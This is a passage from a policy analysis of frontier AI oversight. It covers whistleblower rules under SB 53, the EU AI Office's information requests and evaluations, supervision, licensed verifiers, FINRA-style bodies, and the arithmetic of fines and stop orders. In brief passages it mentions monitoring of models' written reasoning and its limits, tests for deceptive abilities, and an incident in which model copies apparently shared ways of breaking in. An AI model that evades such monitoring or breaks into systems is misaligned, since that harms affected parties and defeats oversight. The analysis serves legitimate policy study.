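SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large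 developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported each month, and send the reports to their directors every quarter, except any director a report accuses.

The protection covers only people responsible for safety risk, which may exclude an engineer who discovers a problem while working on training runs. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but a serious danger may not involve one. Extending the protection to everyone who works on frontier models, including contractors, would close most of this gap with little added burden.

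Companies that build products on someone else's model can also alert the regulator by complaining to the European Commission that the model's developer has broken the AI Act. They test models heavily and would notice a fault early, but they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which could provide evidence that helps the office use its more formal powers.

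### The EU's information requests and model evaluations

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Since August 2, 2026, it has also had formal powers, applied in stages, for cases where talks are not enough.

A regulator usually starts by requesting information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act already requires it to draw up, and for anything else needed to judge whether it is complying. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act's panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request if it shows why it needs the information. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before a request is sent. The developer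 remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it.

These requests are a form of patrol carried out through documents. The Office can learn from them what a developer tested and decided, but not about a danger the developer never looked for. It can therefore go on to examine the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the answers to an information request were not sufficient to judge compliance, or if there is a possible systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In the second case, the Office does not have to send an information request first, which would save time in an emergency.

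The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, through an API (the interface other software uses to reach the model) or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also seek to restrict or withdraw a model.

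Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions visiting a company's offices or interviewing its staff. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the Office can do both when it investigates a product that a developer has built on its own model. It seems odd that officials could question people about a chatbot but would have to rely on written answers and technical access for the underlying model, where the more serious risks lie.

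The Office sent its first formal requests on Monday, August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's date of August 29 cannot be right, because Euractiv reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its powers that week, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a spokesman the same day on requests already sent. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, which *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) places on the weekend of August 29 and 30.

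Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. In other requests, it asked companies about copyright and their training data. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, whereas Borak gives that figure for all the requests together, so the safety questions may have gone to far fewer companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. The Commission did not name the recipients in August, but in October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

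The Office titled these letters "Simple request for information". Article 91 requires a developer to answer, but Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a developer that ignored the first. A company could probably delay its answer by some weeks this way. The delay matters little if the question is about copyright, but much more if it is about a model that the company's engineers are already using.

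### Testing before release

The EU can evaluate a model at any time after it comes under the Act. Other governments concentrate on the weeks before release, as the US does with its early-access scheme. Testing at that stage can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer still has time to add safeguards. It is a form of patrol, because officials see how the model behaves and need not rely on the company's description. They will miss abilities that appear after release, when customers connect the model to new tools or the developer updates it.

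To test every important model, the government needs a legal right of access. Companies now usually grant access under non-disclosure agreements, which can limit what testers tell others. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers sign a single agreement to give an evaluating body money and access for several years, including access to unreleased models. A company could not then quietly withdraw the money or the access while continuing to provide the other. This would make a voluntary system stronger, but only a statute could compel access from a developer that refused to sign.

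### Continuous supervision

These tools all give the regulator information only when a developer registers or releases a model, something goes wrong, or an official writes a letter. Bank regulators also assign staff to follow one company all year. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The supervisors read daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, meet everyone from directors to specialists, and choose a few subjects each year for closer examination. They mostly check whether the bank manages its risks well, and leave its managers to run it.

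An AI supervisor could do most of its work remotely, by reading the records that a developer's own safety team relies on and asking the company to repeat a test that gave a surprising result. British bank regulators generally don't station examiners in banks' offices, though one American regulator does. Nuclear inspectors work on site because they have physical equipment to inspect.

One reason to treat frontier developers this way is that their practices can change quickly. Engineers can give an internal model new permissions at any time, even months before a release, and only someone already following the company is likely to hear of it in time. Companies also learn to write fixed reports that meet the requirements but reveal little, and they can't prepare as easily for an unexpected question. There are also few firms to supervise, and five teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would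 total 75 to 100 people.

That is still at least twice the EU's present staff for frontier models. Fees from developers could cover the cost, as they often do in finance, and would be small for companies that spend billions on computing. Finding a hundred people able to do the work would be much harder. A regulator could start with three or four people per company and concentrate on internal use and security, where it learns least from its other tools.

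Developers can fairly object that supervisors would learn their trade secrets and might later work for a rival. The details of training algorithms are among the most valuable of these secrets, but a supervisor rarely needs them to judge whether a company controls its models properly. The law could prevent supervisors from demanding such details unless they give a specific safety reason. It could also bar supervisors from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave the regulator, though this would make hiring them even harder.

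Supervisors' closeness to the company is the most serious problem, because the method depends on it. People who spend years with a company's staff may come to share their view of what is reasonable, and some will hope for a job there. Rotating supervisors between companies reduces this danger but loses some of the knowledge that makes them useful. Even a supervisor who sees a problem may not press hard enough. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. A second team that compares several developers on one subject, such as the security of their model weights, could notice when the team assigned to one company has become too forgiving.

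Supervisors also have wide discretion, since they decide what to ask for and how hard to press for it. Peter Wills, who has argued for supervising AI developers, would let supervisors delay a release or require changes to it. In the United States, where the president can now dismiss the head of almost any regulator, an administration could use constant examinations to punish a developer it disliked. Congress could limit this by requiring a yearly examination plan for each company, written reasons for any demand outside the plan, and a quick way for the company to challenge demands in court. These limits would slow supervisors somewhat, but without them a company that had recently been through a dispute like Anthropic's would have little reason to cooperate.

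### Models that never leave the company

Models used only inside a company are very hard to monitor because outsiders never see them. Under SB 53, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The summary gives the company's conclusions but may leave out the records an official would need to check them, and SB 53 gives the office no power to ask for those records.

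European law is less clear about models used only inside a company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. The Act may therefore cover a model that writes a company's software every day, even though it excludes the same model in a research experiment. A developer could also argue that work done entirely in California puts nothing into service in the EU.

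Even with a clear legal right to the records, officials would have too much to read. A regulator could ask for a live feed of alerts from the developer's own monitoring system, which often works by scanning a model's written reasoning. Küsters doubts that this offers much practical protection, because finding a suspicious step in one record is different from raising an alert across millions of them. In the Hugging Face case, many copies of the models had shared ways of breaking in. The feed would miss whatever the developer's system missed, so supervisors would also need to review a random sample of raw records themselves. They would depend on employees to tell them about problems that appear in no record.

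### Identity checks on cloud customers

A government may also want to know who is training large models on rented computers, since a foreign developer could use American chips without registering anywhere. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. The proposal covered nearly any service on which customers can run their own software, including free trials, so even a student renting a small server would have had to show who they were. Anthropic faced a similar problem under the export controls of June 2026. Identity checks can turn frontier regulation, which is meant to monitor a few companies, into a way of collecting information about the public.

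A threshold would remove most of the intrusion. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips for weeks, far more than ordinary customers rent, so cloud companies could limit the checks to customers who buy computing near that scale. A determined developer might split the work among several accounts or providers. Lowering the threshold to catch this would bring ordinary businesses back in, so it would be better to require cloud companies to look for linked accounts among their largest customers. Even then, the checks would reveal little about a developer that trains models in its own data centers.

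### Protecting what the regulator learns

A regulator that monitors well will collect competing companies' trade secrets and instructions that a criminal or a foreign government would want. Developers will share less if they expect leaks. *Article 78* of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. California exempts incident reports, internal-risk summaries and covered employees' reports from its public records law, and lets only staff with a specific need see material on internal models. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information on incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep readers from identifying the companies.

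Regulators can reduce the risk of theft by examining model weights and sensitive logs on the developer's own secure machines instead of keeping copies. However, the developer then controls the equipment and could interfere with the examination.

Total secrecy would protect sensitive material, but other developers would not learn about weaknesses they might share, and the public could not judge whether the regulator does its job. Nguyen and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure: unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for each developer about its own model, and classified details of the most dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances, inside the intelligence community, would tell evaluators what the government knows about threats so that they could design better tests. The group would not write the tests itself, which should keep the evaluating body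 from becoming an arm of the intelligence services.

Nguyen and colleagues want these tiers in place from the first day, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. CAISSI's experience supports their argument. When White House officials stopped its reports, no law defined which of its findings the public was entitled to see. A legal duty to publish could require the regulator to release at least a rating for every model it examines, and to disclose when it has withheld the reasons for a rating.

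## Handing oversight work to private bodies

A government that can't hire enough experts to supervise frontier developers can have private organizations do part of the work. American proposals use three arrangements, which differ in who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them and who pays.

A self-regulatory organization is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Thomas has designed a detailed version for AI. In a system of licensed verifiers, the government sets a goal and licenses outside organizations to check whether developers meet it, and those organizations compete for the developers' business. Auditors hired by developers usually check only whether a company does what it promised. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have verifiers examine the biggest developers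 and auditors examine a somewhat larger group.

| | Self-regulatory organization | Licensed verifiers | Developer-hired auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The organization, with a government agency's approval | Government sets the goal, and each verifier proposes its own methods | The developer, in its safety framework, above any legal minimum |
| Who checks | The organization's staff, and the agency if it chooses | The verifier | An outside firm that needs no license |
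| Who pays | The industry, through fees or a levy | The developer | The developer |
| Example | FINRA | FRONTIER Act, for "very large" developers | FRONTIER Act, for "large" developers |

Outside audits are voluntary for now under the White House accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo says third-party auditing is one of the few ideas that both the large developers and safety advocates support. The two groups may have different kinds of audit in mind, since an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises without assessing whether those promises were adequate.

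### How FINRA works

American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and their fees pay for it. FINRA's staff write rules for the firms, inspect the firms and discipline those that break the rules. The SEC supervises FINRA and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. An industry governor must have a current or recent association with a member firm, while a public governor cannot have a material business relationship with one. Thomas points out that Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

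The comparison with AI is weakest on the number of member firms. FINRA oversees more than three thousand firms, so a single firm can rarely dominate it. An AI body would start with about five important members, and each would know which rival a proposed rule would hurt.

### Thomas's design for AI

Membership would be compulsory for any company that maintains a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The supervising agency would update this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas doesn't want the organization to control the threshold, because membership determines who bears the costs and who votes, and existing members would be tempted to set the threshold to suit themselves. The agency could also designate individual companies that had clearly arranged their business to avoid the rules.

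Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, which would make it harder for one company to push through a rule that favors it. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, though the agency could veto the choice. There would be no sitting independent governors at the start, so the statute would have to name the first ones or create a committee to select them.

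The board would approve rules and settle disputes. Technical staff would draft the rules, and separate enforcement staff would carry out tests and audits. Thomas therefore wants governors with political judgment and experience of adversarial oversight, more like activist investors than eminent academics.

No rule would take effect without the agency's approval. The agency would also need a way to act when the organization does nothing, because Thomas expects an industry body left alone to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He combines the powers of two existing regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body responsible for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular subject, but cannot penalize an inadequate response. The SEC can rewrite rules itself. Thomas's agency could demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own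 if the organization did not produce an adequate one. To keep a politicized agency from taking over the drafting, the statute would limit the subjects the agency could address and require public comment, written reasons and court review.

The organization's examiners would follow a model from the choice of training data through monitoring after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before its developer could use it, even internally. Most disputes would end in a settlement. The agency could also enforce the rules, but would probably save its limited staff for major violations.

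A levy on companies that provide computing would fund the organization. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so foreign developers that rent American computing would also contribute, and the organization would depend less on any one developer. The statute would set a minimum and maximum levy as a share of spending on computing. The organization would still depend on some developers for money, because Google and some other big cloud providers also develop frontier models.

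Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote or board seat. If a foreign company keeps its model's weights private, American cloud hosts and resellers could offer the model only after the organization had certified the US version. Models with downloadable weights are harder to control because their developers have no reason to cooperate. Companies that deploy these models in the United States would be responsible for them. The agency could test the models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company using a registered model would declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas accepts that determined individuals will still get foreign models, and he expects the rules to work mainly on businesses.

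Most of this needs a statute. Thomas thinks that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust law. The resulting body could write testing guidelines, and the government could buy only from developers that followed them.

### The Google, Hassabis and Bessent plans

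In June, Google published a plan for a FINRA-style body, which it called a "FARO". In the version Nguyen and colleagues describe, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Google also proposed that each country eventually test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

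Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed with a personal essay in July and told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Claims Journal reports that he would have a board of independent technical experts review the models, using tests developed with government agencies and the national laboratories. Thomas would leave that work to staff. Thomas's governors would need to understand AI, but they would not have to be like the experts Hassabis has in mind, who have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

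Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan differs more, because the regulator it would place under the SEC could be a public agency rather than a private body. According to Claims Journal, Wall Street firms would help AI companies set safety standards. This might be a useful check, because banks are obvious targets for hackers and would have reason to oppose weak cybersecurity rules, but they would have less reason to care about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

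The idea has made less progress in Congress, where the three main frontier AI bills rely on a Commerce Department regulator instead.

### Regulatory markets and the FRONTIER Act

The idea of licensed verifiers draws heavily on the theory of regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, applied to AI in 2019. In these markets, the government sets a required outcome, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer must buy regulation from one of them but can choose which, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government revokes the license of any that fail. If it can't tell which ones are failing, developers will choose the most lenient.

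Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that legislators should not fix one testing method in statute, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likewise praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the full text had not appeared ten days later, so the July bill remains the best guide to how verification would work.

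Under that bill, a "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, both for models used internally and for released models.

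To get a license, an organization submits a plan to the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The plan describes the organization's tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. To grant the license, the under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The bill requires the under secretary to revoke the license if the verifier loses its independence, its methods become obsolete or the models it has verified turn out to be too dangerous. A verifier can keep its license in that last case if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

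At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft in private. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days. It has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model.

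The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill's section on verification does not require it to carry them out. Unless a catastrophe is imminent, the main pressure on the developer is publicity, because it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early.

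Under the standard, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier may be able to estimate how much a model would help a terrorist, but weighing that against faster drug research or higher productivity is a political judgment. Two competent verifiers could agree on all the test results and still disagree on whether the safeguards are acceptable, and a developer could choose the verifier that rates AI's benefits more highly. The under secretary could narrow this discretion by regulation.

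### Private money and expert staff

Supporters of delegation start from the difficulty of hiring. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and he doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. He concedes that Congress could in theory give a public regulator freedom over pay, industry funding and faster procedures, but notes that it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organizations and says it has never given them to a direct regulator.

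Private bodies can pay researchers more than a government regulator can, though attracting capable people may not take a million dollars. METR draws them to its private evaluation work for much less. The bigger difficulty is that the companies under examination pay the private overseers.

Credit-rating agencies show the risk of letting firms choose and pay their own assessors. Before 2008, banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to grade them. A bank could switch to another agency if it expected a better grade there, which gave each agency a reason to be generous. The agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed, and investors who had relied on the grades lost large sums.

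An AI verifier could depend on its clients even more than a rating agency did. A rating agency had many customers, while a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have about five potential clients, and losing one could put it out of business. The bill forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the auditor's findings. For verifiers, it leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. But even under a strict ban on payment that depends on findings, an examiner would still want its contract renewed.

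Nguyen and colleagues address this by dividing the work and its funding. Only non-industry funders would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", so developers would not pay for the definition of safety they have to meet. Developers would fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium. Organizations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. One possibility is to pair RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights. Evaluators would have less protection from industry influence because companies would still help fund them, though a funding commitment of several years would make it harder for companies to punish an unwelcome finding.

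A more direct solution would be for the under secretary to assign a verifier to each developer and pay it from a levy. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient verifier, but verifiers would also lose much of the incentive to compete that the theory of regulatory markets depends on. For catastrophic risk, that trade-off seems worthwhile. The US Senate backed a similar idea for credit ratings after the financial crisis, but the final law left the SEC to study it, and the agency never adopted it.

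### Faster rules, and whose rules

The next claim is that private bodies write better rules sooner, because they know the technology and can avoid some of the procedures that slow agencies down. This is plausible for drafting. Engineers from several developers could probably agree on a workable test for a new hacking ability while an agency was still hiring staff who understood it.

Speed matters less if the rules are weak. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, observes that over the past two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. It accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that government must have the final say. Thomas himself is not much more optimistic, and predicts that an industry body would do only the minimum.

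His main protection against capture is the board's independent majority. Nguyen and colleagues note a persistent worry about "composition drift", in which public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board moves away from the public's priorities even though the number of public seats doesn't change. For example, a former official might begin advising an investment fund that holds AI shares. Strict limits on outside income, checked every year, would help.

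Thomas's method of appointment also lets developers block anyone they expect to be tough, because each new independent governor needs the approval of a majority of the industry governors. He reasonably wants governors whom the industry respects, but the industry may respect people it expects to be lenient. It would be safer to let the industry governors comment on candidates without a veto, even if this produced a few governors the developers disliked.

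Licensed verifiers avoid part of this problem because they don't write binding rules and can improve their tests without waiting for a new regulation. But the system can't start until the government writes its own rules. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to issue regulations on safety frameworks and on licensing verifiers, using the ordinary federal procedure, which includes public comment.

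### Supervising the supervisors

Delegation keeps the public in control only if officials can tell good private oversight from bad. To license a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to decide whether its tests for biological or hacking risks are sound, which takes much the same knowledge as running them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that another proposal's requirements would bind developers only in proportion to a testing center's capacity.

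Delegation still reduces the number of people the government needs, though they have to be just as skilled. A few government experts can review a verifier's methods and repeat some of its tests, while the verifier's larger staff handle the records and the hundreds of routine checks. The July bill does little to fund those experts. It charges developers a fee to be listed in a public register, but the fee covers only the cost of running the register, and the section on verification has no fee for supervising verifiers.

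Fathom says verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Judging verifiers by outcomes works well when failures are common. If restaurants inspected by one company keep making their customers sick, officials will soon notice. But the FRONTIER Act is about events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A careless verifier could go years without such a catastrophe and appear as successful as a careful one. Officials would have to judge verifiers by near misses and repeated tests, which would still require experts.

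Lawsuits would do little to discipline verifiers, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from liability for catastrophic harm unless a victim can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few organizations would take on work in which a single mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill goes further than necessary by shielding even negligent verifiers. Congress could instead cap damages for negligence and require verifiers to carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to monitor their work.

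The bill does have one useful check from outside the Commerce Department. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

### The private nondelegation doctrine

American law limits what a private body can do. Courts let Congress delegate some of its lawmaking power to agencies if it gives them an intelligible principle to follow. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, courts are stricter about delegation to private bodies, because these bodies are not accountable to voters and may be regulating their own competitors.

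Two coal cases show the limit on delegating government power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected to giving some companies power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

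A private AI organization could therefore draft a rule, but developers would not have to obey it until a government agency had adopted or approved it. Thomas notes that some courts also require that the agency be able to edit private rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the law behind horse racing's new private authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules, and Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. Thomas expects similar legal trouble if only a private body can enforce the rules, which is one reason he would let the agency enforce them too.

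The doctrine makes it harder for Thomas's private board to be independent of the president. The board's rules are lawful only if a government agency controls them, and the more freely the agency can edit the rules, the more influence the president has over them. Requiring public comment and written reasons would make interference slower and more visible. These requirements could not make the board fully independent, and a court might well reject a design that did.

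Licensed verifiers probably face less legal risk because, under the FRONTIER Act, they assess and recommend, while the commerce secretary decides whether to stop a model. Congress could fix the weakness that Fathom identifies if it made every recommended correction compulsory, but verifiers would then be giving orders to companies, and the doctrine would become a serious obstacle. Letting the under secretary review a correction and then order it would avoid this problem but add some delay.

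### Government checks first

ARI argues that the government should do the checking itself at first, because no independent private market for this work exists yet and one will take time to develop. The government could gradually hand the work over if a healthy market emerged, but it would still approve each private assessor and keep the power to act when one failed. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch.

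This argument is strong because there are so few developers. Private inspection is most useful when there are thousands of sites to visit, as in food safety or finance. With five companies, a market of competing verifiers might be two or three organizations dividing a handful of contracts, and the government would also be paying to supervise them.

The FRONTIER Act's timetable also shows the danger of relying on a market that doesn't exist. Existing developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary first licensed one able to take on a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. Congress could have the testing center assess the very large developers until the duty took effect, provided it also funded the staff.

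But a government that does all the checking can also hide what it finds, as when White House officials stopped the testing center's reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must publish each verifier's report in redacted form, so an administration could not suppress a finding by telling its staff to keep quiet, though it could still threaten the verifier's license. A government-first system would need a similar duty to publish, or it would lose one of the benefits of using outsiders.

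ARI doesn't say how officials would know that a private market was healthy enough to take over. Officials could have a verifier and the government's testers examine the same model separately, then compare their findings. This would show whether the verifier kept missing serious problems before the government depended on it. The FRONTIER Act already lets the under secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If a verifier repeatedly found the serious problems that the government's testers found, officials could let it do more on its own while still repeating a sample of its work.

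## Penalties, stop orders and approval before release

When a verifier or a government tester finds a serious problem, somebody needs the power to act on it. A penalty punishes a company after it breaks a rule. A stop order requires a company to suspend or correct something dangerous, even if the company has broken no rule. An approval requirement bars a company from releasing a model until the regulator approves it.

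Penalties, stop orders and approval requirements differ mainly in who loses when the evidence is unclear. To collect a fine, the government has to prove that the company broke a rule. In an American civil case, it usually has to show that a violation is more likely than not, and to send someone to prison, it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. For a stop order, the government has to prove a danger instead of a violation, and the law may let it act on less evidence. Under an approval requirement, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough.

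Evidence about whether a frontier model is dangerous is often unclear. Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone make biological weapons, for example, were inconclusive. Those results would not have justified a fine, and a stop order based on them would have been hard to defend, but a regulator with approval power could have refused approval until the company added safeguards.

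### When a fine deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare what they stand to gain with what they risk. For a company that thinks this way, breaking a rule does not pay if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects the breach and wins its case, F is the fine, and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could earn an extra €300 million by skipping two months of required safety work. The EU's AI Act caps its fine at 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion. Even if the European Commission always imposed the maximum, the fine would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were above 25%. At 10%, the expected fine would be €120 million, leaving the developer with a gain of €180 million. Deterring it would then require a fine of more than €3 billion,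 or 7.5% of turnover. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and with a fine of €400 million, the chance of detection would have to be above 75%.

The chance of detecting a breach varies greatly from rule to rule. Anyone can see that a company has failed to publish its safety framework, so even a modest fine should be enough to deter that. But if an engineer gives an internal model extra permissions, few people outside the company can tell, so a 3% cap on fines may be too low. A regulator that can't raise the cap can still improve deterrence by spending more on monitoring.

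The American fines are smaller. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, as introduced in July, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation for each day it continues. If the imaginary developer's figures were in dollars, one violation lasting two months would cost it at most about $60 million, far less than its $300 million gain, even if detection were certain. However, a court could count several violations, and the attorney general could also ask it to order compliance. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, instead makes $1 million a day the minimum, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

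Penalties for defying a stop order are higher, at up to $10 million a day in the FRONTIER Act and, according to Broadband Breakfast, $20 million in Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. But a company with $40 billion in annual sales takes in about $110 million a day and might keep a popular model running despite either fine. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order, since a company can't reimburse an executive for prison time as it could for a fine.

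Raising a penalty can lower the chance that anyone imposes it, because prosecutors and judges hesitate to destroy a company over a breach that did little visible harm. A huge penalty may therefore fail to make up for poor detection, although Becker's formula seems to suggest that it can. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed penalties on this scale in a bill that would ban superintelligence, break up companies that violate the law and imprison their executives for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

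The formula also assumes that the company acts knowingly. Anthropic's test incidents came from a configuration error, and nobody had weighed a fine against a gain. The prospect of a fine may still make a company check its settings more carefully. It does less to prevent harm from dangers the company doesn't know exist, and it has no extra effect once the possible losses exceed everything the company owns.

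According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would make developers liable to third parties harmed by their models' unintended actions. Liability suits an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim survives and can eventually identify the developer. The payment rises with the harm, and the victim has a reason to pursue the case even if officials don't. But if a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, most victims would collect little.

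### What a stop order has to weigh

A stop order concerns harm that has not happened yet, so the developer's gain from breaking a rule is the wrong comparison. The order is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the cost of delay:

q × H > C × T

Here q is how much the order reduces the chance of the harm, H is the size of the harm, C is the daily cost of keeping the model off, and T is the number of days it stays off.

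If a stoppage costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day, a 45-day order costs $900 million. An order that expensive is justified if it lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.9 percentage points, but if the disaster would cause only $1 billion in damage, the order must lower its chance by more than 90 points. A legal threshold of $1 billion therefore covers some cases that require near certainty and others in which a 1% chance is enough. A good test would require less certainty as the possible harm grows.

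No official can estimate these chances to a tenth of a percentage point, and a guess of 1% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The arithmetic is more useful for showing which evidence matters. Only harm that the order would prevent counts, so it mattered in June whether other public models could match Fable. The order's downsides include more than lost sales, because a model that helps attackers find software flaws also helps the people who repair them.

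A five-day order in the same example costs $100 million, and a reduction of 0.1 points would justify it. The law can therefore reasonably let officials impose an order lasting a few days on thin evidence, but require much better evidence for one lasting a few months. Wrongly allowing a release is also harder to correct than wrongly delaying one, because nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them.

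### Four American proposals

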